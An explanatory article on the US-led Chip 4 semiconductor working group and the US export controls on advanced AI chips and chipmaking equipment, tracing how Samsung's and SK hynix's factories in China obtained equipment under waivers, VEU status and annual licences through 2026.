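# The Chip 4 grouping and US export controls on advanced AI chips

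## What the October 2022 controls restricted and why they reached Korean factories in China

Chip 4 is the popular name for the US-East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group, whose members are the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The group first met on 28 September 2022, nine days before the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips.

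### Who supplies what

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models, and producing one involves several countries. American companies are strongest in design. They take around half of the world's chip revenue, according to *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Many of them own no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) and pay contract manufacturers, mostly in East Asia, to produce their designs. The United States relies mainly on Taiwan for the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and on South Korea for the most advanced memory. Japan makes fewer chips than it once did, but the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (2023) puts Japanese firms at 35% of the world market for chipmaking equipment and 50% of the market for materials, such as wafers and their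 light-sensitive coatings. American firms also make equipment, including some machines for which China had no foreign substitute in 2022.

When Chip 4 was still a proposal, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that these four economies held a majority share in every part of the supply chain. That claim fits lithography poorly, because the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers with light, come from the Dutch company ASML, and the Netherlands is not in the group.

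### The limits on AI chips and supercomputers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers export controls, published the legal text of the October 2022 controls as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It justified the restrictions by citing China's use of AI and supercomputers for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, described a broader change of policy, from trying to stay a couple of chip generations ahead of rivals to seeking "as large of a lead as possible".

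For AI chips, BIS set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both.

- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions over all its connections. Traffic to and from volatile memory, the kind that loses its contents without power, did not count.
- Its processing score was 4800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers in each operation.

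Multiplying by bit length makes speeds on numbers of different lengths comparable, since a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which scores 300 × 16 = 4800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score. If a chip had several modes, the exporter had to use the highest score, calculated at the maximum speed the manufacturer advertised.

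The data-transfer condition reflects how developers train large models. They split the work across many processors that must keep passing results to one another, so a fast processor with slow connections is less useful in a large cluster. The weakness of the rule was that such a processor is still somewhat useful there.

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia, the American AI chip designer, that it needed a licence to send its A100 and newer H100 chips to China or Russia, S&P Global reported. The A100 also met both conditions of the October controls, which applied to chips with a processing score of at least 4800 and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but had a slower interconnect, below the transfer limit. Because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, this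 change was enough to remove the licence requirement.

BIS closed the gap a year later. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned that chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips they covered. The revised entry has no data-transfer condition. In a reply to a public comment in the same document, BIS wrote that it was keeping the condition, but its 2023 press release confirms the removal. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this condition. From then on, a score of 4800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip, and the A800 needed a licence.

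Even with the condition removed, a buyer could get around the controls by replacing one restricted chip with several weaker ones, since three chips that score 1600 each add up to 4800. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 1600 or more now fell under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more. A chip that scores exactly 1600 reaches that density if it has about 270 square millimetres of logic silicon or less (1600 ÷ 5.92).

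A lower tier with lighter controls covered chips that scored from 2400 up to 4800 with a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92, and chips that scored 1600 or more with a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92. Exporters could send these to China under an exception that required them to notify BIS beforehand. The entry did not cover chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres unless they scored 4800 or more.

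The 2022 rule also covered supercomputers as whole machines. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations per second) of computing power at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). An exporter who knew that a chip would go into such a machine in China could need a licence even if the chip was well below the AI-chip thresholds.

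### How US law reached chips made in Taiwan

Taiwanese fabs make most of the restricted chips, so a limit on exports from the United States alone would have done little. BIS therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. It wrote two new versions of the rule, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. It also widened an existing version for 28 Chinese organisations already on its blacklist, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and several national supercomputing centres.

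A chip above both 2022 thresholds can require a US licence even if a Taiwanese fab makes it for a designer with no American connection. The requirement applies if an essential machine in the fab is the product of certain US technology and the seller knows the chip will go to China. Since advanced fabs depend on American machines, this covers practically every advanced AI chip. BIS also required a licence for certain AI-chip production technology that a Chinese company sends out of China, so a Chinese designer could not freely order its own chips from a foreign fab.

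The version for advanced chips covers chips, the computers that contain them and related technology, but does not list chipmaking machines. A Japanese or Dutch toolmaker whose products fell outside US jurisdiction could therefore keep selling to China unless its own government objected. Companies warned at the time that Chinese buyers would buy elsewhere, and US officials conceded that the controls would weaken if other countries did not join. CSIS described the measures, which followed inconclusive talks with allies earlier in 2022, as unilateral.

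### The limits on equipment and people

The equipment half of the rule was the one that caught the Korean companies. Part of it is a list of machines, mostly tools that deposit very thin layers of metal on a wafer, which needed a licence for any destination in China. The wider part depends on where the goods are going. An exporter needed a licence to supply any item under US jurisdiction, down to a spare part, for chip production or development at a fab in China that made any of the following:

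- logic chips with non-planar transistors (those that rise above the surface of the silicon), or of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer;
- DRAM, the fast working memory of a computer, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, the half-pitch being half the distance between neighbouring lines in the circuit;
- NAND, the flash memory used for long-term storage, with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

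Exporters who could not find out what a fab made still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment and related goods. None of the usual exemptions applied, including the one for replacement parts.

BIS also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to obtain a licence to ship, arrange shipments of, or service equipment for these fabs, even if it was wholly foreign. This gave Washington some control over machines that the foreign direct product rule did not reach. ASML reportedly told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. At least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms were US citizens who faced a choice between their jobs and their status in the United States.

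The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated licence applications differently depending on who owned the fab. Applications for Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial. If the owner was headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, which are lists of allied and partner economies that include South Korea and Taiwan, BIS would judge each application on its merits, considering the level of the technology, the fab's customers and its compliance plans. This milder policy applied only to manufacturing items. Applications to send advanced AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial whoever owned the buyer.

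### What the Korean fabs in China make

Samsung has a large NAND fab in Xi'an. SK hynix, the other big Korean memory company, makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, where it bought Intel's business in a deal that began to close in December 2021. The end-use limits depended on a fab's location and products, so they applied to these three fabs just as they would to a Chinese competitor's.

The Korean fabs were also advanced enough to fall under the controls. Xi'an's older product had 128 layers, exactly the NAND limit. The C2 plant at Wuxi had moved to a DRAM generation that TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, counted as restricted. TrendForce estimated that the plant held about 13% of the world's DRAM capacity. All three fabs have since moved further past the limits or are preparing to.

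The 2022 shares in the table below come from Walt Coon of the consultancy Yole Intelligence, as reported in Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix to be spared brunt of China chip crackdown*. The 2025 shares are estimates from TrendForce's *Memory Giants' China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026). The layer counts come from TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi'an to 236-Layer NAND* (2026) and Kwon's Korean news report *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (2026).

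| Fab | Product | Limit in the 2022 rule | Technology in 2026 | China's share of the company's output, 2022 | Same share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 128 layers or more | 236 layers, moving to 286 | 38% of NAND | 30–35% of NAND |
| SK hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 18 nm half-pitch or less | "1a" generation | about 50% of DRAM | 35–40% of DRAM |
| SK hynix, Dalian | NAND | 128 layers or more | 192 layers, moving to 240 or more | 25% of NAND | 40–45% of NAND |

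The two sets of shares come from different firms, so small changes from one to the other probably mean little. Kwon puts Xi'an at about 40% of Samsung's NAND in October 2026, well above TrendForce's range for the previous year. The rise in Dalian's share seems more reliable, because SK hynix converted one of its Korean NAND fabs to DRAM during the last downturn. By any of these figures, each company depended on China for at least a quarter of a main product line.

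Memory makers must regularly upgrade their fabs because each generation of chips packs more data onto a wafer. A plant that cannot install new machines ends up selling an outdated product against cheaper rivals. China's YMTC raised its share of the Chinese NAND market from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung and SK hynix both lost share. The Korean companies responded by investing more. Samsung put 465.4 billion won into its Xi'an plant in 2025, two-thirds more than the year before, and SK hynix spent over a trillion won on its Wuxi and Dalian plants combined. They always needed American permission for the controlled equipment, first as one-year waivers and later in other forms.

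### Memory and AI compute

The Samsung and SK hynix factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian make memory chips, not AI processors, so the thresholds that separated the A100 from the A800 do not affect their output. The permissions the two companies obtained for these factories concern the part of the rule that restricts chipmaking equipment.

Memory still limits what an AI processor can do. The processor has to fetch a model's parameters and intermediate results before it can calculate with them, and it sits idle if they arrive too slowly. To supply data faster, the industry uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which DRAM chips are stacked and placed beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. The 2022 test for AI chips left this connection out, since traffic to volatile memory did not count towards the 600 gigabytes. BIS controlled HBM itself only later.

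Wuxi's link to HBM is indirect. Its latest upgrade prepares it to make DDR5, the ordinary working memory of servers and personal computers. HBM is also made of DRAM, so it competes with DDR5 for factory space. The Korean outlet The Bell, cited by TrendForce, reports that SK hynix expects to fill its next Korean fabs with DRAM, which leaves the second phase at Dalian as the only real site for more NAND. The Chinese fabs therefore seem to help HBM production by taking on other work that would otherwise need space in Korea.

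AI data centres need fast NAND drives for training data and saved models. Revenue at the five largest NAND suppliers rose 83.7% in one quarter at the start of 2026, to more than $38.9 billion, which TrendForce attributed to cloud companies' demand for storage drives. Samsung had 31.6% of the market and SK hynix 17.6%. Samsung told Reuters in October 2026 that it was upgrading its Xi'an factory to meet growing demand from clients around the world, including in the United States.

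## What the four governments discussed in Chip 4

Two Chip 4 meetings are documented, both held online. The first was a preliminary meeting on 28 September 2022, and the second was a one-hour session of senior officials on 16 February 2023. Most public information about them comes from Taiwanese and Korean officials, several of them unnamed, who spoke to reporters afterwards.

### The American proposal

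Washington probably worked out the Chip 4 idea in 2021 and took it to Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei in March 2022, which would explain why sources give both dates for the proposal. According to the Financial Times' *US struggles to mobilise its Asian 'Chip 4' alliance* (2022), the plans were a year old by September 2022, and Tech Wire Asia also says the United States started the group in late 2021. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Holds Closed Deputy Minister-Level Meeting to Discuss 'Chip4'* dates the offer to the other three governments to March 2022. The news agency ANI published *US plans semiconductor alliance with Taiwan, South Korea, and Japan* (2022) on 29 March. Tom's Hardware's *U.S.-Proposed Chip 4 Alliance Faces Opposition from Partners* dates the proposal itself to 2021, but it relies on the Financial Times article, which dates only the drafting.

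The public learned of Chip 4 through the Korean press, which presented it as a plan aimed at China. The South China Morning Post's *Washington said to eye chip alliance with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan* cited a Korean news portal as saying that Washington wanted to hold back China's young chip industry and that Seoul did not find the proposal "fully acceptable". Bae and Jo's *US Asks South Korea for Response on Joining 'Chip 4 Alliance'* reports that US officials used a more neutral name, the East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Network. In July 2022, these officials hoped to hold a first working-level meeting by the end of August and asked Seoul to reply by then. Japan and Taiwan had already responded positively.

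The four governments held no Chip 4 meeting in August. That month, South Korea's foreign minister, Park Jin, said his government expected to attend one, and a Taiwanese official replied that nobody had told Taiwan's government about it, according to Asia Financial's *Taiwan Says It's Yet to be Told of Asian Chipmakers Meeting*.

### Why the first meeting took six months to arrange

Washington presented Chip 4 as a constructive project, separate from its export controls and investment screening. The Financial Times described the plan as a forum where governments and companies would coordinate on supply security, training, research and subsidies. The other three governments each had reasons to hesitate.

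South Korea had the most to lose in China. Mainland China and Hong Kong took around 60% of its chip exports, according to The Diplomat's *The Chip 4 Alliance Might Work on Paper, But Problems Will Persist* (2022). Koreans also remembered China's economic retaliation after their government agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system. The retaliation cost South Korea more than $7 billion, according to an estimate cited in *How the United States Can Build a Chip Alliance in Northeast Asia* (Taylor and Corrado, 2022). China would find it harder to punish the chipmakers, according to the Diplomat article, because Chinese firms relied on Samsung and SK hynix for technology they could not get elsewhere.

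Park told his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, that South Korea would attend to protect its national interests and did not aim to exclude "any specific country". His government called the group a "consultative body" and avoided the word "alliance". Kyung Kye-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip business, wanted Seoul to get China's understanding before negotiating with the United States. *Preliminary 'Chip 4' meeting expected next week as China monitors* (Jo, 2022) reported that President Yoon Suk-yeol was more supportive and called the group "necessary". But Seoul committed only to the preliminary meeting. A US official told the Financial Times that South Korea had in effect already decided to join because it did not want to be left out.

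Taiwan wanted a seat in Chip 4. The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, Washington's main economic initiative in the region, did not include Taiwan, and Taipei mostly discussed technology with Washington bilaterally. Regular Chip 4 meetings would have been an important step towards bringing Taiwan into talks among several governments, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Challenges and Opportunities for the "Chip 4" Group*. President Tsai Ing-wen promised partners a reliable supply of "democracy chips". But China was Taiwan's largest trading partner and supplied many of the raw materials its chipmakers used. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former US economic security official, told the Financial Times that it was "absurd" to expect Taiwan and South Korea to move in lockstep with Washington on China.

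Japan's economic security minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported work with the United States on supply chains but warned that security measures should not restrict business or damage innovation. Japan was also in a dispute with South Korea over the two countries' history, and since 2019 it had restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers need. A Japanese official said South Korea's membership could limit what the group was able to do. Taylor and Corrado wanted the four governments to make settling this dispute a priority.

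Beijing objected before the group had met. In July 2022 Shu Jueting, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, warned Washington against "damaging and splitting" the supply chain and said that a "discriminatory and exclusive" group could make shortages worse. The Chinese ambassador in Seoul, Xing Haiming, met twice with Yang Hyang-ja, a Korean lawmaker and former Samsung executive, to discuss chip cooperation. Yang told him in September that joining was "not a matter of choice" for a country so reliant on the United States. Jo reported that, by Yang's account, Xing was by then opposing the group less insistently than in July and was more curious about where it was heading.

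### The two meetings

The American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy in Taipei, hosted the preliminary meeting on 28 September. According to *Taiwan says U.S.-led 'Chip 4' group discussed supply chain resilience* (Wu, 2022), South Korea sent its top representative in Taiwan, and Japanese and Taiwanese officials also took part. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said the participants had exchanged views and that she hoped they could discuss working together on problems like the recent chip shortage. No public account gives the meeting's length or mentions a specific proposal. The Global Taiwan Institute noted that the governments announced neither a formal agenda nor a follow-up meeting.

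The institute hosted another meeting on 16 February 2023, this time for senior officials. South Korea's chief delegate came from its mission in Taipei, while director-general-level officials from its foreign and trade ministries only observed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US-Japan-Taiwan 'Chip 4' Operation Begins in Earnest*. Taiwan's foreign ministry said in a short statement on 25 February that the officials had mainly discussed how to keep the supply chain resilient and how they might cooperate in future, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says US-led Chip 4 alliance held first senior officials meeting*. The ministry did not say who had attended. A Taiwanese economy ministry official told the Taipei Times that the meeting lasted an hour and that the American side stressed how well the members' strengths complemented each other.

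Taiwan's diplomatic status explains much of this format. China claims Taiwan, and Japan and South Korea were reluctant to join a formal intergovernmental group that included Taiwan. A senior Korean official told the Financial Times that South Korea had sought assurances from the US that China could not interpret Taiwan's participation as a challenge to the One China policy. Video calls hosted by an unofficial embassy meant that ministers from the four governments were not seen meeting in person. For South Korea at least, they also meant that a diplomat posted to Taipei took the lead while the officials in Seoul responsible for chip policy listened.

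### The early-warning system

The only concrete proposal from either meeting was Taiwan's suggestion of an early-warning system, in which the four governments would tell one another about supply-chain problems as soon as possible, each covering the part it knew best. Taiwan and South Korea would focus on manufacturing, Japan on materials and the United States on its role as a major market, according to Bloomberg's *US, Asian partners discussed supply chains in 'Chip 4' talks*. The Taiwanese official who spoke to the Taipei Times also wanted the system to include chipmaking equipment.

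The system was meant to catch shortages like the one during the pandemic. Corrado's *Clash or Consensus* attributes that shortage mainly to the industry underestimating demand, and partly to natural disasters and the pandemic itself. A system that monitored only factories and materials would have missed much of the problem. The American part of the plan could have helped if it included forecasts of chip buyers' orders, but no public description is that detailed.

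Taiwan's economy ministry said the early warning system would help secure chips for cars, Jennings reports in *US-led semiconductor alliance setting up 'early warning system' to protect supply chains*. Carmakers had halted production during the chip shortage. Many of the chips they need are relatively simple, far less advanced than the AI chips that the October 2022 controls restricted. Sean Su, a technology analyst in Taiwan, noted that chipmaking takes more than a hundred materials from many sources, which would make even the materials part of the system hard to run.

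The bigger difficulty was that companies hold most of the useful information. A fab's spare capacity, its stocks of chemicals and its customers' orders are commercial secrets, and Chip 4 would have brought together the governments of direct competitors. According to a US official, Seoul worried that the group might ask Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, which compete for contract manufacturing, to share technology. Some Koreans also suspected that Washington would use the group to help the American firms Intel and Micron. Tom's Hardware doubted that the Japanese memory maker Kioxia would want to develop even basic technology with Samsung or SK hynix.

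No company took part in the February meeting, according to Bloomberg's Taiwanese source, although the original plan was for a forum of governments and companies. *Japan, U.S., South Korea, Taiwan launch 'Chip 4' talks for supply chain*, a summary on the exam-preparation site Adda247, reports that officials from industry organisations attended. Both accounts could be true if trade associations joined without their member firms, but Bloomberg is the better source. A warning system run by governments alone would have depended on what companies chose to tell them.

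There is no public sign that the system ever operated. Jennings reported that the group "will set up" such a system, but accounts of the meeting describe only a discussion and a Taiwanese proposal. No later reports describe a contact point, a procedure for sharing data or an actual warning.

No later meeting of the group is documented. The four governments could have met again without announcing it, since news of the February meeting took about a week to come out. But more than a year after that meeting, *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply* (Lee, 2024) still called Chip 4 a "proposed" alliance.

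### Whether Chip 4 was an instrument of the export controls

Many journalists thought Chip 4 was aimed at China. Silicon UK's *US-Led 'Chip 4' Alliance Holds First Senior-Level Meeting* described the group as an initiative to restrict the development of China's chip industry. Sujai Shivakumar of CSIS told the Financial Times that Washington had designed it "partly to slow China's progress". Some coverage also conflated Chip 4 with the US export controls. Reports on the February meeting quoted China's complaint about America's "selfish hegemonic interest", but that complaint concerned the US chip restrictions.

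Analysts who looked at the group in autumn 2022 were less certain. The Global Taiwan Institute thought the members could use it to coordinate export controls if they all agreed, but expected slow talks with few results. It saw more promise in direct US-Taiwan cooperation on controls. Corrado found it unclear whether the group would share information, diversify suppliers, coordinate investment or export controls, or do some combination of these.

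The first meeting, on 28 September, came nine days before the October controls, which shows that Washington was pursuing both policies at once. The timing probably owed more to the partners' hesitation than to a plan, since US officials had wanted to meet by the end of August. The meeting could hardly have shaped the controls, because Nvidia had received its licence notice a month earlier and BIS must have written most of its long, technical rule before the meeting. American officials might have used the call to warn the others about the controls, but outsiders cannot tell because no agenda was published.

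More is known about the February 2023 meeting. The official who spoke to the Taipei Times said the meeting did not touch on export controls or relations with China. Bloomberg's source said the parties "held off" on export controls, so they may have meant to return to the subject. Both sources were Taiwanese officials, possibly the same one, and Taipei had reason to play down anything that might provoke Beijing. But their account fits what else is known about the meeting, which lasted only an hour and produced a proposal about shortages.

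The lack of any joint rule is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on what an official chose to tell a reporter. Chip 4 produced no export restriction, common list of controlled goods or promise to enforce American rules. The unilateral October controls applied to Taiwanese fabs without Taipei's consent, though Wang said soon afterwards that Taiwanese companies would comply. To get other governments to limit their own exports of chipmaking machines, Washington made an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands, and the Netherlands was not in Chip 4.

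The United States could also have used membership as leverage over South Korea. Park Jea-gun, a professor of electronics engineering at Hanyang University, argued before the first meeting that South Korea should tell China it had no choice, because it could not make memory chips there without joining. The two Korean chipmakers needed American permission, which gave Seoul a reason to keep Washington content. But the companies feared that joining would bring both American restrictions on their Chinese fabs and Chinese retaliation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. No public account shows that the United States made membership a condition of the waivers the two companies received.

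## How Samsung and SK hynix kept their factories in China supplied

In October 2022, the US gave Samsung and SK hynix a one-year authorization to equip their Chinese fabs. The companies moved to validated end-user (VEU) status in 2023 and have used annual licences since BIS ended that status on 31 December 2025.

An order for a single machine shows how these permissions differ. Suppose Samsung orders an etching tool for its Xi'an NAND fab from Lam Research, an American toolmaker. The tool cuts the deep, narrow holes that run through the stacked layers of memory cells. Samsung may want it to replace a worn-out machine, or to add to the fab's existing machines so that it can process more wafers. Under the October 2022 controls alone, Lam needed a licence in both cases, and BIS would have judged each application on its merits because the fab's owner is Korean.

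### The one-year authorization of October 2022

Within days of publishing the controls, BIS gave both companies a waiver. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* describes it as permission to keep supplying certain controlled equipment to their Chinese factories. BIS does not appear to have published the waiver's text, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which machines it covered or what conditions the companies accepted.

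Lam could therefore send the replacement tool to Xi'an without a separate licence, provided the waiver covered that type of machine. It could probably send the additional tool too, since no public account of the waiver mentions a limit on capacity. But the waiver lasted only one year, a short time for planning an expansion. An etching tool needs parts and servicing from its maker for the many years it is in use, and Samsung could not know in 2022 whether it could still get them in 2024.

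### How VEU status worked

BIS created the VEU programme in 2007, long before the chip controls. A company applies to have a particular facility in China or India approved, and a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviews the application. If the committee approves it, BIS publishes the facility's address with a list of eligible items, and suppliers can ship those items there without individual licences.

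The companies accept several duties in return. BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) lists civil use only, US approval of the facility's customers, measures to protect the technology, and technology roadmaps. They must also keep records, report to BIS and submit to reviews, which can include site visits. The committee can change the list of items or remove the facility.

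SK hynix's Wuxi plant had been on the list since 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an plant since 2013. In October 2023, BIS changed the range of items they could receive, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. Xi'an could now receive anything under US jurisdiction that it needed to develop or make NAND, and Wuxi anything it needed for DRAM. The one exception was equipment for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced kind, along with its specialised parts, software and technology. The exception mattered more at Wuxi, because chipmakers use EUV for the newest DRAM but not for NAND.

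The rule also exempted the two plants from the end-use limits on advanced fabs and from the matching limits on work by Americans, so Lam's American engineers could install and service the machines. In the same month, BIS tightened its equipment controls, but the two plants could still receive the newly restricted items, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Items Eligible for VEU Program* (2023).

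Under this arrangement, Lam could ship both the replacement and the additional etching tool to Xi'an without a licence. The published entry sets no limit on quantity and does not distinguish maintenance from expansion. BIS may still have agreed limits with Samsung privately, for example through the roadmaps.

The October 2023 rule did not change the entry for SK hynix's Dalian fab, which was still listed under the name of its former owner, Intel. The broad new permissions for Xi'an and Wuxi therefore do not explain how Dalian obtained controlled tools after the one-year authorization ended.

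### The revocation of August 2025

On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would remove all three fabs from the list. The rule, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on 31 December, 120 days after publication. It still listed the Dalian fab under Intel's name, although Intel had completed the sale to SK hynix earlier that year. BIS did not have to consult the public first, because US export control law exempts such rules from notice-and-comment requirements.

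BIS set out its policy for the period after that date in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It intended to grant licences that let the companies operate their existing fabs, but not licences "to expand capacity or upgrade technology". Until 31 December, Lam could still send Samsung either etching tool under the old status, whatever its purpose. After that, Lam would need a licence for both, and BIS intended to approve only the replacement.

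BIS estimated that the change would add 1,000 licence applications a year, or about four every working day across the three fabs. It put the extra paperwork at 495 hours, allowing 29.7 minutes per form. That figure excludes the time a fab might spend waiting for an answer while a machine is broken.

The US treated TSMC's fab in Nanjing, which makes logic chips advanced enough to fall under the controls, in much the same way. The Taiwanese company received a one-year authorization in 2022 and VEU status later. The published revocation did not list Nanjing, but TSMC said in September 2025 that Washington had told it the fab would lose its status on the same day as the Korean-owned fabs. TSMC then received an annual licence for 2026. This suggests that Washington was applying a general policy on foreign-owned fabs in China, not settling a dispute with Seoul.

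### The annual licences for 2026

Annual licences spared the companies most of those 1,000 applications. According to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), each licence lets suppliers ship certain equipment and technology to a fab for a year, up to set quantities. Kwon reports that the Commerce Department issued the 2026 licence for Dalian in December 2025, so it was in place when the VEU status ended.

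If Samsung's licence for Xi'an works the same way, Lam can ship the replacement etching tool as long as the licence lists that type of machine and Samsung has not used up its quota. Samsung would therefore have to predict a year ahead how many machines will wear out, and apply again if it guesses too low. Lam would need a separate licence for the additional tool, and BIS has said it does not intend to grant one.

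Upgrades are harder to classify. Samsung is moving to 286-layer NAND at Xi'an and aims to process 5,000 wafers a month with the new technology by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027, according to Kwon. More layers mean deeper holes, which take longer to etch, so the fab may need more etching tools to process the same number of wafers. Each wafer also holds more data, so the factory produces more memory even if it processes no more wafers. Samsung can then accurately say that it is not adding capacity, if capacity is measured in wafers.

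BIS's policy rules out licences for upgrades as well as for expansion, but the agency seems to have allowed at least some upgrading. In Kwon's report, which draws on Reuters, a source says SK hynix has approval to make NAND of up to 240 layers at Dalian. Both companies say they are consulting closely with the US government. It is not publicly known how much of the equipment for these conversions Washington has licensed. The companies may also be buying equipment while they can. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks* that both were raising spending on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 even as access to Western tools became less predictable.

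### Whether VEU status was a loophole

BIS called VEU status a "Biden-era loophole" that let a few foreign companies bring in equipment without licences while no American-owned fab in China could. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, said the government was particularly concerned with loopholes that put US companies at a "competitive disadvantage".

The complaint about unequal treatment was accurate, but "loophole" describes the status poorly, because US officials granted it deliberately and it gave them a say over the fabs' customers. "Biden-era" fits only the 2023 expansion, since both companies' listings dated from the Obama administration. The disadvantage to American chipmakers was indirect. Intel had sold its Dalian fab, and Micron, the main American memory maker, produces its wafers outside China. Micron therefore had no similar fab there waiting for equipment,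 though it could gain if its Korean rivals' Chinese fabs fell behind.

Security was a stronger argument for revocation. Advanced machines in China could help Chinese chipmakers if the technology leaked or if Beijing took control of the fabs, and under VEU status the number of such machines could grow without a new decision in Washington. BIS did not make this argument in its announcement. It also did not accuse Samsung or SK hynix of breaking the conditions, either there or in the legal text.

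The immediate worry in South Korea was disruption to production, according to *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025). The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES expected competitors to benefit, in *Samsung and SK Hynix VEU exemption revocation opens door for Micron* (Liang and Chen, 2025). The article's full headline also names Chinese chipmakers. If customers in China cannot get enough modern memory from the Korean fabs, some will buy it from YMTC, which US export controls are partly meant to hold back.

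The feared disruption did not happen in 2026, because the annual licences arrived in time and both companies kept investing. The warning about Chinese competitors has more support. YMTC's recent gain in the Chinese NAND market was about twice what Samsung and SK hynix lost together, according to figures Kwon cites from the research firm Omdia. The revocation may have had little to do with this, since the Korean fabs could still replace their machines and YMTC was improving its own products. But YMTC already makes small quantities of 294-layer NAND, while SK hynix reportedly has approval for only 240 layers at Dalian, so the limit on Dalian does little to slow China's chip industry.

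### The empty cleanroom at Dalian

The limit on expansion had its first big test in 2026. According to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026), SK hynix finished a second production building at Dalian, known as Mod B, in 2023, during a slump in the memory market. It has since installed some machines there, but part of the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a fab processes its wafers, is still empty. Dalian is the only NAND production site for Solidigm, the American subsidiary that SK hynix built from Intel's former business.

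Solidigm wanted to fill the space with American equipment. It planned to invest about $45 billion in two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, but only if it received approval for Dalian. Extra production in China would help pay for the American plants and supply customers until those plants opened. The Trump administration faced a difficult choice over the offer, because it was pressing SK hynix to manufacture more in the United States while trying to limit the company's production in China.

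The company's talks began well. In late August, Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the officials seemed excited about the American factory. Company executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between then and early November and drafted several versions of the licence applications with the department's help. But in late October, Kessler repeated that the United States did not want more American tools going to China for upgrades or expansion. The department did not formally reject the request.

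SK hynix argued that it was only installing equipment in an existing cleanroom, not building a new facility, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. The company told Reuters in October that it was not trying to increase capacity, which is hard to reconcile with its plan to use higher output at Dalian to finance New York. Its argument works if capacity means floor space, but the number of working machines is a more useful measure for BIS. By that measure, installing an etching tool in a previously empty part of Mod B adds capacity even if the building is three years old.

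Besides approval from Commerce, SK hynix needed the Treasury to waive restrictions on American investment in China. Treasury officials said they would wait for Commerce to decide. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on US-China economic relations, expected any deal to need White House approval.

Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported on 4 December that Solidigm had given up the New York plan. Commerce had still not granted the licences for the additional equipment. A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment, but one of Reuters' sources said a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. Lower prices would have reduced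 the money extra production at Dalian could raise for New York, so the project might have been in trouble even with the licences. Solidigm said it was still considering sites worldwide and had made no decision.

SK hynix needs a separate licence to keep its existing Dalian lines running in 2027. The company was still negotiating it in early November, and as of 4 December there were no reports that Commerce had issued it. The 2026 licence also came in December, so this is not necessarily a sign of trouble. Without a new annual licence, suppliers would probably need individual licences from January, even for replacement machines.

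### Who negotiated the permissions

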